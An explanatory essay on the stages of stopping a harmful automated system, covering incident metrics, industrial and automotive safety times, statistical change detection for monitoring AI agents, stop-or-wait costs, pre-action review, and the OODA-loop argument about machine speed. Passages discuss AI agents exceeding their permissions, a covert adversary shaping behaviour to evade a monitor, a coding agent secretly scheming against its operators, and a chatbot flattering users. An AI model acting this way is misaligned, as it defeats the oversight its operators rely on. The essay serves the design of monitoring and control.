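# How long it takes to stop an automated system: detection, diagnosis, decision and actuation

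## The four stages between the start of harm and an effective stop

An automated system is a machine or program, such as a thermostat, trading program or customer-service chatbot, that acts without a person approving each step. Once it starts to do harm, it generally continues until someone or something intervenes. This takes time because somebody has to notice the harm, work out what is wrong, decide to stop the system and carry out the stop. People who run reactors, pipelines and large websites pay close attention to these delays because a fault can do much more damage in a week than in a minute.

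AI systems are subject to the same delays, though they fail in different ways. A chatbot may give dangerous advice, a model may get worse after an update without anybody noticing at first, and an AI agent (a model that takes actions through software tools over many steps) may do things its operators never permitted. To limit the damage, it helps to know which stage takes longest when an AI system fails and which stages a law can shorten. These may be different stages, because a legislature can probably require a shutdown button more easily than it can require somebody to notice a failure in time to use it.

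### From onset to effective halt

A garden sprinkler on a timer illustrates the stages. At 1:00 a.m. its valve fails to close, and water starts running downhill into a neighbour's cellar. This is the *onset*, the moment the system begins to behave harmfully, whether or not anyone knows. The valve may have been corroding for months, but the corrosion did no harm until then. Mace (2020) makes the same distinction in *Generic mitigations*, an essay on handling software outages, by placing the creation of a problem before the start of damage in her timeline.

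*Detection* is the stage from onset until a person or a monitor registers that something is wrong. Here it takes six hours and ends at 7:00, when the neighbour goes down to her cellar and steps into water. *Diagnosis* is the stage of working out what is wrong and which system is responsible. It takes her forty minutes, as she suspects the washing machine, then a burst pipe, and finally follows the wet ground to the fence and sees the sprinkler running at 7:40.

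*Decision* is the stage in which someone with authority chooses to stop the system, or a preset rule requires it. The tap is in someone else's garden, so she phones the owner, who is travelling. He asks whether she is sure, worries about his seedlings, and at 8:00 tells her to go in and close the tap. *Actuation* runs from that decision until the stop has taken effect everywhere the system runs. She finds the tap and closes it, and the water stops at 8:05, once the pipe has drained. This is the *effective halt*, after which the system can cause no new harm. The whole episode lasted 7 hours and 5 minutes, of which detection took about 85%.

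In software the gap between order and effect can be much longer than five minutes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method from safety engineering to AI, works through the case of a system that monitors chat messages for threats. After the operators decide to change what the monitor looks for, the change still has to get through testing, deployment cycles and approvals, and the new kinds of threat go unnoticed in the meantime. (Strictly, an approver who can still refuse belongs to the decision stage.)

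The halt can also be less complete than it looks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual analysis without measurements, distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. If several copies of a model are running, or other programs use its outputs, switching off one machine may leave the rest of the process running. If the owner had installed a second faulty sprinkler on another tap, 8:05 would not have been the effective halt.

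Researchers have long divided the work of human operators in much this way. To help choose which parts of a job to automate, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses nearly the same list in its method for estimating how likely plant staff are to fail at a task: detection, understanding, decisionmaking and action execution. It adds a fifth function, coordination between teams. This is a sensible addition, since once the neighbour had found the water, the phone call to the owner took 20 of the 65 minutes left before the effective halt.

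Cloud computing companies divide the time differently. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test for software that diagnoses cloud failures, gives the standard sequence as detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation, where triage means judging how severe a problem is and assigning it to a team. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) has six stages. The four-stage sequence has no decision stage, presumably because the engineer on call already has the authority to act and deciding takes too little time to record. A separate decision stage seems worth keeping for AI systems, because the person who discovers the harm may be a user or an outside researcher who cannot switch anything off, and the organisation that can may not want to. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that the technical ability to stop a system can coexist with strong practical pressure to keep it running.

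### Overlaps, repeats and omissions

Real incidents do not always go through all four stages or follow this order. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's incident records, notes that mitigation often accompanies diagnosis because engineers want to end the harm as soon as possible. Finding the responsible team can take several rounds of discussion and reassignment. Sometimes the sequence starts again. Mace describes engineers who move traffic away from a server that is producing errors, then see the same errors half an hour later when the next server receives the same faulty release.

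Engineers can often stop the harm before they diagnose its cause. Mace uses the term *generic mitigation* for an action that reduces the harm from many kinds of failure. The most common is a *rollback*, which replaces a faulty version with an earlier one. An engineer who sees errors begin just after a new release can restore the old release without knowing which line of code was wrong. The neighbour could have done something similar at 7:01 by shutting off the water to the whole street, if she had had the key and the residents had been willing to go without water. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* advises engineers in a major outage to resist the instinct to look for the root cause, get the system working as well as they can, and save the logs so they can investigate afterwards.

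Mace argues for this because a team can build a general-purpose stop in advance, while learning to understand problems faster is very hard. A team that could find its problems easily, she reasons, would mostly not have caused them. She concedes that some diagnosis remains, enough to tell what kind of failure it is, as the traffic example shows. The stop also has to work when it is needed, and she thinks far too many teams discover only during an outage that their rollback is unsafe.

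A preset limit also removes the need for a human decision during the incident, because someone made that decision when the device was installed. A device that shuts the supply after 500 litres would have ended the flood while everyone slept. Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017), in *The Calculus of Service Availability*, use a downtime allowance to argue for automatic stops. A Google service that aims to be available 99.99% of the time can be down for about 53 minutes a year. They set aside 26 of those minutes for failures in other services on which it depends, spread the rest over the outages they expect, and arrive at 17 minutes for each full outage: 2 for monitoring to raise the alarm, 5 for the engineer on call to start investigating, and 10 for an effective remedy. Waiting for a person will often use up that time, so they recommend that mature services trigger safe rollbacks automatically,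 provided the team trusts its monitoring.

### Stopping and repairing

Closing the tap did not repair the valve. Suppose a plumber replaces it at 17:00 the next day, 40 hours after onset. Until then the garden goes unwatered, but no more water enters the cellar. Drying the cellar is a separate job.

Google's *Practices* distinguishes stopping a problem in an online service from fixing it permanently. Operators can stop the problem by turning off some features for a while, or by sending users to another copy of the service that still works, and make the permanent fix later.

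When a website goes down, the outage is usually the harm, so ending the harm means restoring service. But if an AI chatbot gives dangerous advice or an AI agent acts out of bounds, the activity itself is the harm, and the quickest way to end it may be to shut the system down. A company's record of restoring services quickly is therefore only indirect evidence of how quickly it could shut one down.

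### How the clock changes the figure

Three measures appear often in the records. *Mean time to detect* (MTTD) is the average time from the onset of an incident to its detection. *Time to mitigate* is the time until harm to users ends, even if nobody has fixed the cause. *Mean time to repair*, resolve or recover (MTTR) is the average time to restore service, but organisations differ on when they start and stop measuring it. Organisations usually take these times from incident records and from postmortems, which are written accounts prepared after an incident, most with a timeline.

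In O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* (site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running), Martin Check of Microsoft's cloud service Azure starts the clock when customers first feel the impact, even if monitoring missed it. His time to mitigate is the sum of the time to detect, the time to engage the right engineer and the time to fix. Azure's time to detect was ten times as long when customers discovered an outage as when monitoring caught it, and a clock started at the alarm would not have captured this difference. MetricFire's *How To Measure MTTR, MTTA, and MTTD*, a guide from a monitoring vendor, counts MTTR from detection, while Amazon Web Services' *Understanding availability* includes detection time in MTTR.

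GitLab, which runs a platform for software developers, explains how it calculates MTTR in its handbook page *Incident Metrics*. The measurement ends at mitigation, so it is what Azure would call time to mitigate. Although the "M" stands for "mean", GitLab reports the median over the past 30 days. If nobody recorded when the impact began, GitLab measures from when staff declared the incident, which leaves out the detection stage. A separate visual guide with the same title distinguishes mitigation, when the severe impact is over, from recovery, when the system works normally again.

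The four figures below all describe the same sprinkler flood, assuming the neighbour "declared" it when she found the water.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Sprinkler |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTTR, GitLab, start of impact unrecorded | Declaration of the incident | Mitigation | 1 h 5 min |
| MTTR, GitLab, start of impact recorded; time to mitigate, O'Reilly | Start of impact | Mitigation | 7 h 5 min |
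| MTTR, MetricFire | Detection | Service fully restored | 34 h |
| MTTR, Treynor and colleagues | Start of malfunction | Normal behaviour resumes | 40 h |

The abbreviation TTE means the time to engage an engineer at Azure, but it means the diagnosis time in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of incidents in services that run trained AI models for users. That study reports percentiles instead of averages. The 75th-percentile time to mitigate was about 32 hours in April 2025 and about 49 hours in May. Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, considers averages poorly suited to tracking whether a team is improving.

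### What a shorter stage is worth

Suppose that a company's chatbot starts giving harmful answers after an update. In this invented example, it takes 72 hours for anyone to notice, 4 hours to trace the answers to the update, 1 hour for a manager to decide to withdraw it and 10 minutes to replace it everywhere. Detection accounts for 93% of the total, which is 77 hours and 10 minutes.

If the company halves diagnosis, decision and actuation together, it saves 2 hours and 35 minutes, or about 3% of the total. If it halves detection alone, it saves 36 hours, or about 47%. Even if diagnosis, decision and actuation were instant, the total would fall by less than 7%. In general, making a stage *k* times as fast saves a fraction *s*(1 − 1/*k*) of the total, where *s* is that stage's share. Computer engineers know this reasoning as Amdahl's law.

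The advice reverses when the stages take different shares of the total time. Treynor and colleagues allow 17 minutes in total, including 2 for detection and 10 for the remedy. Halving the remedy time would save 29% of that total, compared with 6% for halving the detection time.

The calculations so far assume a constant rate of harm, so every saved hour prevents the same amount. If the rate grows, the last hours are the most harmful. Suppose the chatbot's rate of harm doubles every day, perhaps because users pass the harmful answers on. After *t* hours the rate is 2^(*t*/24) times what it was at onset, or 9.3 times after 77 hours and 10 minutes. If 36 hours are saved, the system halts when the rate is only 3.3 times the original. This cuts the final rate by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, and the total harm over the episode by a factor of about 3.6. The 2 hours and 35 minutes saved on the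 other stages would lower the final rate by about 7%. An hour saved in diagnosis still prevents as much harm as an hour saved in detection, but far fewer hours can be saved there.

These sums assume that the stages happen one after another. If engineers diagnose the problem and prepare a rollback at the same time, speeding up the quicker task saves no time. A more sensitive monitor detects harm sooner but also interrupts engineers more often for harmless problems. The statistical theory of detection delay quantifies this trade-off.

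The NRC compares the time plant staff need for an action with the time available to take it, and treats both as uncertain. If *P*t is the probability of failing for lack of time and *P*c the probability of failing because of a mistake, the overall probability of failure is 1 − (1 − *P*c)(1 − *P*t). With a 5% chance of a mistake and a 20% chance of running out of time, staff fail 24% of the time. Even if training eliminated mistakes, they would still fail 20% of the time.

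A legal requirement that every operator be able to withdraw a chatbot within one minute of deciding to do so would save 9 minutes out of 77 hours in the invented case. A rule about the speed of the remedy could save a much larger share of Google's 17-minute allowance, where the remedy takes up more than half of the time.

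## How quickly a fault can be detected, and how quickly a stop must come

An allowance of 17 minutes suits a website but would be too long for a runaway chemical reaction or a car that has begun to steer itself into the next lane. How fast a stop has to be depends on how long the system can misbehave before something serious happens, and safety engineers estimate that interval when they design the plant or car. Statisticians have worked out how soon a monitor can distinguish a real change from chance variation. If the monitor needs longer than the interval allows, somebody has to act on an alarm that may be false, or check each action before it takes effect.

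### Time budgets in plants and cars

Engineers who build safety systems for refineries and chemical plants work to IEC 61511, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its first part, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), defines *process safety time* as the time between a failure in the process, or in its ordinary controls, and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. A safety function might be a sensor that closes a valve when the pressure climbs too high. Process safety time is "a property of the process only", according to a note in the standard. Better equipment can respond faster but cannot lengthen this time, because the pressure rises at the same speed whether the sensors are good or bad. For every safety function, the designers must specify a response time that brings the process to a safe state within the process safety time. EEMUA's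 *Process Safety Time*, a definition from an association of industrial equipment users, adds that the response should be quick enough even under worst-case conditions.

Suppose a tank's inlet valve jams open and the tank overflows ten minutes later. The process safety time is ten minutes, but the safety function has less, because the level sensor triggers the shutdown only when the liquid reaches a set mark, say at minute six. The refining trade magazine PTQ, in its *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), counts only the remaining four minutes as available response time. Dearden's *Specifying SIF Response Time* (2022), a note on safety instrumented functions (SIFs), also measures the available time from the trigger point, since the time of the original failure may be unknown.

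Engineers commonly use a rule of thumb that the response should take less than half of the process safety time, so it matters when the clock starts. If the process safety time is counted as ten minutes, the limit is five, and a five-minute response starting at minute six ends after the tank overflows. Counting it as four minutes lowers the limit to two, and the valve closes by minute eight. A speaker from a safety consultancy on Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* calls the official definition of process safety time "only partially helpful" for setting equipment response times and describes work on a separate term, maximum equipment response time.

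Dearden considers the 50% rule somewhat arbitrary. The margin is there because equipment gets slower: valves stick and sensors foul. He would estimate the slowing directly and require that

sensor time + logic time + valve time < process safety time − trigger delay,

where each time on the left is the one expected at the end of the equipment's service period, and the trigger delay allows for a sensor that reacts slightly late. In the tank example, 240 seconds are available. A new sensor takes 10 seconds, the logic 1 and the valve 100, which makes 111 seconds and satisfies the 50% rule. Now let the valve slow by 7% a year, the sensor by 2% and the logic by 0.5%, which are Dearden's suggested defaults for a valve prone to fouling, a clean sensor and electronics. After ten years the response takes 215 seconds. If the trigger may come 30 seconds late, only 210 are left, and the tank overflows.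 Dearden therefore wants engineers to time the equipment during routine tests and repair it once it is slower than planned. Software has no seals to wear out, but a shutdown command can probably slow down too, as engineers add more copies of a model and more programs that depend on it.

IEC also requires a manual stop, such as an emergency push button, that works independently of the automatic logic, unless the plant's specification provides otherwise. Once the safety system shuts the process down, the process must stay down until someone resets it.

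ISO 26262, the international standard for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, uses a similar quantity. The *fault tolerant time interval*, according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), is the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024), a study of how to arrange a car's computers, gives the rule that follows from it:

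fault detection time + fault reaction time < fault tolerant time interval.

If a fault in the steering motor could push a car out of its lane after 200 milliseconds, a design that detects the fault in 80 milliseconds and switches the motor off in another 90 has 30 milliseconds to spare. The inequality leaves out diagnosis and decision because the engineers settled them in advance, as with a preset limit on the sprinkler.

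Finding the interval is harder than applying the rule. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) points out that ISO 26262 calls for engineers to divide the interval appropriately but gives very little guidance on how. Engineers can record exactly when a fault occurred, but according to *Process Improvements* they judge the start of the hazardous event subjectively. When a function is spread over many components, each adds some delay. A central computer reacts faster, but if it fails, everything that depends on it fails too. The same trade-off applies to a single off switch for many copies of an AI model.

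*Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) applies the car industry's intervals to networks of connected devices, and they could also be applied to AI systems. These standards measure the interval from the fault, before any harm occurs, so a stop within the interval prevents the harm. For an AI agent, the interval might run from its first step outside its permissions to its first irreversible step. That could be an hour or a few seconds, depending on what the agent can access. For a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, there is hardly any interval, because the user reads the answer as it appears. The safe state can also be unclear. IEC notes that some processes are safe only while something keeps controlling them, and an agent halted halfway through moving a customer database may leave it worse off than if the agent had finished or never started.

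### How soon a monitor can know

Suppose an AI agent's error rate rises from 1% to 3% after an update, and a monitor marks each action as right or wrong. One wrong action is weak evidence of a fault, because the agent also made mistakes before the update. The monitor has to keep checking actions until chance is an unlikely explanation for the errors.

The statistician E. S. Page proposed a rule for this in 1954, the cumulative sum or *CUSUM*. The monitor keeps a running score. After each action it adds the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of what it just saw if the change has happened, divided by the probability if it has not. In the example a wrong action adds ln(0.03/0.01), or 1.10, and a correct one adds ln(0.97/0.99), or −0.02. The score never falls below zero, so a long good record does not build up credit against later failures. In the notation of *Quickest Change Detection for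 Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023), slightly simplified, the score after action *n* is

Λ(*n*) = max(0, Λ(*n* − 1) + ln(*p*₁(*x*ₙ)/*p*₀(*x*ₙ))),

where *x*ₙ is the observation and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are its probabilities before and after the change. The monitor raises the alarm when the score reaches a threshold. If the threshold is ln γ, false alarms come at least γ observations apart on average, a result that *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023) attributes to the statistician Tze Leung Lai.

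While the agent errs 1% of the time, the score tends to drift downwards and stays near zero. At 3% it climbs by about 0.013 per action. Statisticians call this average climb the Kullback–Leibler information, *I*, and measure it in nats (units of the natural logarithm). For right-or-wrong observations, *Quickest Change Point Detection with Measurements over a Lossy Link* (2025) gives the formula

*I* = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*₁) ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)).

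In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden proved that when false alarms are rare, no rule can have a worst-case average delay much shorter than

ln γ / *I*

observations. "Worst-case" means that the change comes at the least convenient moment, after the least helpful history. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula simply: keeping false alarms γ observations apart requires ln γ nats of evidence, and each observation supplies *I* nats on average. CUSUM attains this limit. Under Lorden's criterion it is in fact the best possible rule for every permitted rate of false alarms, as *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes.

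For one false alarm per million checks, ln γ is 13.8, and each check gives 0.0132 nats of information, so detection takes about 1,050 checks. In that many actions the agent makes about 31 mistakes, compared with 10 or 11 before the update. If it takes one action a second and the monitor checks them all, the delay is about 18 minutes. If the monitor checks one action in a hundred, the delay is about 29 hours, and the agent makes about 2,100 extra mistakes in that time.

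Lorden's formula is exact only in the limit of ever rarer false alarms, and it overstates the delay when each check carries little information. A CUSUM rule that raised exactly one false alarm per million checks would need closer to 600 checks here, which would take about 10 minutes with full checking and 17 hours with sampling. Sampling is about a hundred times slower by either estimate. However, a million checks take three years with sampling instead of 12 days, so an operator who samples could accept more false alarms per check and reduce the delay somewhat.

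A stricter limit on false alarms delays detection only slightly. Making them ten times rarer adds ln 10 / *I*, about 175 checks, or 3 minutes at one a second. The size of the change in the error rate affects the delay far more. If the error rate rises to 10%, each check yields 0.144 nats of information and the formula gives 96 checks. If it rises only to 1.5%, each check yields about a twelfth as much information as at 3%, and the formula gives about 12,600 checks, or three and a half hours.

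Some AI failures are easy to detect in this sense. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* studies how soon a detector can tell that a language model has started to make things up, using a signal that carries about 3.5 nats per token (a word or part of a word). With one false alarm per hundred tokens, the minimum delay is ln 100 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. That many false alarms would interrupt nearly every paragraph, but allowing only one per million tokens raises the minimum delay to just four tokens or so. This is short enough to catch a false statement while the model is still writing it, provided the detector works as well on new subjects as on those used to build it.

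### Failures that do not fit the formula

The calculation assumes that the monitor knows what failure looks like, but Lorden also found rules for cases where the size of the change is unknown. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work, such a rule can come close to the minimum delay for every size of change within a given family, once false alarms are rare. The monitor therefore doesn't need to know whether the error rate will rise to 2% or 5%, but it does need to measure a quantity that the fault changes. If an update makes a chatbot flatter its users into bad decisions while its factual error rate stays at 1%, a check on facts gives no information about the change, so *I* is zero and the formula gives an infinite delay.

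The simple version also assumes that observations are independent. Lai extended the bound to observations that depend on each other, and *Asymptotically Optimal Pointwise and Minimax Quickest Change-point Detection for Dependent Data* (2015) also proves similar limits for averages of higher powers of the delay. These results still require the average information to settle to a constant, and a monitor can reach the limit only if it knows how each observation depends on the earlier ones. AI mistakes often come in clusters, since one misunderstood request can spoil everything the agent does afterwards. If one such request produces ten errors in a row, the score in the example rises by 11. Two of them close together push it past 13.8 although the agent has not changed, so false alarms come far more often than once in a million checks.

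The checks may be wrong. Suppose the checker misses half of the agent's mistakes and flags 1% of its correct actions as mistakes. The measured error rate is then 1.5% before the update and 2.5% after it. Each check yields 0.0027 nats, and the formula gives about 5,000 checks, nearly five times as many as with a perfect checker. For a coding agent, the checker might be a set of software tests. For an agent that answers customers' letters, it may be another language model that itself misses some kinds of mistakes.

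Finally, the agent may try to avoid detection. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) studies Lorden's problem for a change that moves closer to normal behaviour as the permitted false alarms become rarer. In the ordinary problem the evidence per observation, *I*, is fixed, so the delay grows only with the logarithm of γ. Here *I* falls as the evidence needed rises, so the delay grows faster. Raising the threshold against such an adversary therefore adds more to the delay than the 3 minutes calculated above.

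### Stopping on an unconfirmed alarm

When the alarm sounds, the operator can stop the system at once or keep it running while someone checks whether the alarm is real. Let *p* be the probability that it is real, *H* the harm per hour if it is, *T* the time needed to confirm it, and *C* the cost of stopping a system that was working properly. Waiting costs *pHT* on average, because a real fault goes on doing harm while people investigate. Stopping costs (1 − *p*)*C*, because a false alarm leads to a needless shutdown. The cost of shutting down a system that really is faulty appears on both sides and drops out. Stopping at once is therefore cheaper when

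*C* < *pHT* / (1 − *p*).

Suppose an alarm has a 10% chance of being real, a real fault does $1 million of harm an hour (*H*), and confirming it takes 30 minutes (*T*). Waiting for confirmation costs $50,000 on average, so stopping at once is cheaper if a false stop costs (*C*) less than about $56,000. The operator should therefore sometimes stop a system that is probably fine. In general, the operator should stop when the probability of a real fault exceeds *C* / (*C* + *HT*). With the same harm rate and confirmation time, that threshold is about 1% if a false stop costs $5,000 and two thirds if it costs $1 million.

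If the harm starts at the same rate but doubles every ten minutes, waiting half an hour does $1.7 million of damage instead of $500,000, and stopping is worthwhile if a false stop costs less than about $187,000. When the harm rate is constant, the harm from waiting grows in proportion to *T*. The cost of a false stop does too, if it consists only of the business lost while the system is off and the system restarts as soon as the check is finished. The operator should then stop whenever an hour of downtime costs less than about $111,000, however long confirmation takes. Slow confirmation favours stopping when part of the cost of a false stop is fixed, such as the work an agent loses when interrupted.

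The 10% chance that an alarm is real depends on the monitor and on how often the system fails. At one check a second, a million checks take 11.6 days, so the CUSUM rule in the example raises a false alarm about that often. If real faults come once in 104 days, there are nine false alarms for each real one. Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection of each real fault by 3 minutes, which costs about $49,000, but 53% of alarms are then real, and the operator can stop at once even if a false stop costs $550,000. If a false stop costs $50,000 and the operator stops at every alarm, the company avoids about eight false stops per real fault, which saves about $405,000, compared with the $49,000 cost of slower detection.

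False stops can cause harm as well as lose money. IEC requires designers to specify a maximum rate of *spurious trips*, which are shutdowns without a real cause, and notes that a trip that is safe for one function may be dangerous for another. A hospital that switches off its triage chatbot on a false alarm may leave patients without advice. *C* has to include such harm, and then it can be hard to put a price on either side.

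The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. If the company bears a tenth of the $1 million an hour and strangers bear the rest, the company's own threshold drops from $56,000 to $5,600, and it will rationally wait in cases where stopping would be better for everyone combined.

A *pause by default* is a compromise that keeps the system running when the alarm sounds but stops it after a set time unless someone has shown that the alarm is false. This limits *T*. If the alarm has a 10% chance of being real and the harm is $1 million an hour, a four-hour investigation costs $400,000 on average, and a 30-minute limit cuts this to $50,000. The drawback is that the system stops unnecessarily when the alarm is false but staff cannot show this in time.

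### Review before an action takes effect

If someone or something checks each action before it takes effect, a held action does no harm however long the check takes. The term *pHT* disappears for that action, leaving only the drawbacks of the delay.

Review stops only the mistakes that the reviewer catches. Suppose it catches 90% of the mistakes of the agent whose error rate has risen to 3%. Of the 31 mistakes made while the monitor gathers its evidence, about 3 take effect. Review also has to cover every action that could do harm. At one action a second and 30 seconds per review, 30 people would have to be reviewing at all times. If they wrongly reject 1% of correct actions, they hold up more than 800 a day. A company can reduce the work by holding only the actions that nobody can undo, such as payments and deletions, but somebody must have correctly identified those actions beforehand.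 If they are one in a hundred, a single reviewer is busy less than a third of the time. Random checks on one action in a hundred would take the same amount of reviewing, but would need about 29 hours to reveal the change in the error rate.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, work through such a scheme for a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its robots' software. They start with the claim that the company will take the agent down once it confirms that the agent is scheming, meaning that it secretly works against its operators. They raise the objection that detection and take-down need time, during which the code may reach a test cell or a product. Their solution is to check every change before it enters the shared code, so that the delay that matters is "the pipeline's rather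 than a person's".

Several automated tools check every change on systems that the agent cannot alter, and two people review the changes that affect safety. This does not rely on the reviewers being cleverer than the agent. The case exists only on paper, and the evidence needed to support it, including how long it takes to suspend the agent and how often the alarm is false, is still "to be gathered".

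Reviewing changes one at a time can also miss harm that an agent spreads over several of them. Barrett and colleagues therefore add an analysis of everything the agent has contributed. They concede that this control has no standard precedent and may find the problem only after some of the code has been merged. The company then has to suspend the agent, trace everything it has written since the last check that found no problems, remove that code from every build and hold it until someone has rechecked it.

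Suspending the agent does not remove code from robots that customers already have. Barrett and colleagues propose an audit of every affected version, a recall if the audit fails, and physical safeguards on the robots to limit the damage until then. The halt is complete only when the last faulty robot has been repaired or withdrawn, long after the agent has stopped.

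## The OODA loop and the argument that machines outpace their overseers

Engineers build the response to a sudden steering fault into the car because no driver could react in time. Some writers on AI and war claim more broadly that human oversight stops working once machines observe, decide and act faster than people can. They often borrow their vocabulary from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a military theorist. Boyd divided what a fighter does into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, a cycle known as the *OODA loop*.

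### Boyd's loop

Boyd retired in 1975 and spent the next two decades developing a set of briefings, which he gave nearly 1,500 times but never turned into a book. The slides were published after his death as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018). He started from air combat, where he wanted a fighter that could gain speed, lose speed and turn more quickly than its opponent. He then generalised that the winning side operates at a faster tempo than its opponent or, better, gets inside its opponent's loop.

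Boyd argued that the faster side has the advantage because its opponent loses track of what is happening. A commander who sees an enemy column moving north may send his reserves north, but by the time they set off, the column has turned east. After this happens enough times, he can no longer make sense of what he sees, and he overreacts to some threats and underreacts to others. Boyd advised speeding up one's own loop while slowing the opponent's, for instance by distorting what the opponent can observe.

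Boyd called orientation the most important part of the loop because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. He used the word for the picture of the world that a person brings to a situation, formed by inheritance, culture, experience and current events. He was talking about OODA loops by the mid-1970s but did not draw one until the 1990s. Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* describes his sketch of June 1995, which has orientation at the centre. Feedback paths carry the results of decisions and actions back into observation. Two more arrows run straight from orientation to observation and to action, so a trained person can act on a familiar situation without stopping to decide. Boyd also labelled the decision a hypothesis and the action a test.

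The familiar diagram of four arrows in a circle shows none of this. Boyd never drew it, according to an appendix to the printed briefings. But he was partly responsible for it, because he was still describing the loop as a linear sequence in 1989, as Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* reports.

Drawing the OODA loop as a circle leaves out one way it can go wrong, which is through the effect of orientation on observation. People whose orientation is mistaken look in the wrong places and misread what they find. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* calls this "incestuous amplification". While the neighbour with the flooded cellar suspected her washing machine, she had no reason to look at the fence, and going round the loop faster would only have made her check the hoses sooner.

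Osinga's book-length study of Boyd, *Science, Strategy and War* (2007), set out to correct the view that victory goes to whichever side completes the OODA loop fastest. Lind, who worked with Boyd for about 15 years, takes Osinga's central point to be that the loop cannot sum up Boyd's work, in the review *John Boyd's Book*. According to a 2025 paper from HCSS, a Dutch think tank, Boyd thought speed alone was not enough and saw the true advantage in disrupting an adversary's orientation.

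Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, reports critics' complaints that the loop is too simple, overrates speed, and has little to offer outside air combat, for example in nuclear crises or insurgencies. Some call it pseudoscience, and Johnson grants that it struggles to meet the standards social scientists set for a testable theory. Defenders such as Osinga reply that the critics misunderstand what kind of idea it is. Johnson calls it a "helpful analogy" for how commanders think, and Boyd never intended it as a rigorously tested model. If so, the loop provides terms for an argument about machines but is not evidence that the faster side wins.

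### How the loop fits the four stages

Boyd's steps look much like the four stages of stopping a system. Observing corresponds to detection, orienting to diagnosis, deciding to decision and acting to actuation. His shortcut from orientation to action also has a counterpart, when an engineer recognises a familiar pattern of errors and rolls back the release at once.

The OODA loop fits the detection stage poorly. Detection happens once in an incident, whereas a person or monitor observes repeatedly. The monitor that needs about 1,050 checks to notice that an agent's error rate has tripled completes about 1,050 loops during detection and does nothing in any but the last. A short loop therefore does not guarantee quick detection. Orientation matters as much for detection as for diagnosis, because an observation looks wrong only to someone who expected something else.

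At the other end, Boyd's action step finishes when a person has acted, while actuation lasts until the stop has taken effect everywhere. The loop has an advantage here because, if an action is a test, the next step is to observe whether it worked. An operator who checks will find the second sprinkler.

An OODA loop also describes a single party. When the neighbour phoned the owner, both were observing, orienting and deciding. The call took twenty minutes because the owner had to reach the same understanding of the flood that the neighbour already had, so neither person's speed alone explains the delay.

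### The tempo argument

In its general form, the argument runs as follows:

1. A machine completes its loop faster than a person.
2. Whoever completes the loop faster changes the situation before the other has understood it, so the slower party keeps responding to a situation that has passed.
3. To oversee a machine, a person has to understand what it is doing and intervene in time.
4. A person therefore cannot oversee a machine that works at machine speed.

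The difference in speed between a machine and its overseer is an empirical matter and varies with the task. A trading program reacts in milliseconds, but an AI agent may wait minutes for a software test to finish. Experiments have measured how long people need to notice a fault and take over. Whether the faster party leaves the slower one behind is also an empirical question. Boyd argued that it does, citing cases from military history such as Germany's defeat of France in 1940, but critics can object that he chose cases that fit his claim. For an AI system, the quantity to estimate is how much irreversible harm it can do in the time a person needs to respond. The oversight described in step 3, in which a supervisor watches a machine and reacts, is partly a design choice, and engineers can arrange it differently.

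Speed also affects some stages much more than others. Suppose a monitor checks every action of the agent whose error rate rises from 1% to 3%. The agent makes about 31 mistakes before the alarm whether it takes one action a second or a hundred, because a faster agent also supplies evidence faster. The alarm sounds after about 18 minutes in the slow case and about 10 seconds in the fast one. If a person then takes ten minutes to confirm the fault and stop the agent, the slow agent makes 18 more mistakes and the fast agent makes 1,800. The tempo argument is therefore strongest for diagnosis and decision, where people need a certain number of minutes however fast the machine runs.

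### War at machine speed

Daniels reports in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (2021) that many strategists expect AI to bring victory by helping them decide faster than their opponents. According to Johnson, the US Department of Defense wants a decision cycle faster than its adversaries', and writers in the Chinese army's newspaper expect AI to automate the loop for autonomous weapons.

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US military policy on autonomous weapons, distinguishes three arrangements for human control in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). With a person *in the loop*, the machine stops after each task and waits for approval. With a person *on the loop*, it carries on unless the supervisor intervenes. With people *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene in time. A supervisor may be on the loop officially but out of it in practice. For example,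 a brake and steering wheel help an attentive person in a slow self-driving car, but at highway speed in dense traffic they give an inattentive person "merely the illusion of control".

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Scharre extends this to whole wars. Navies and armies have had automated missile defences since at least the 1980s, because people cannot respond to several incoming missiles in time. He thinks such automation could spread over several decades until swarms of drones respond to each other along an entire front, faster than anyone can direct them. Some Chinese scholars call this point a "battlefield singularity". The machines might then escalate a conflict in what Scharre calls a *flash war*, much as trading algorithms have driven sudden market crashes. Exchanges can suspend trading when prices move too violently, but he sees no good way to pause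 a war, a contrast he had already drawn in Foreign Policy (2018).

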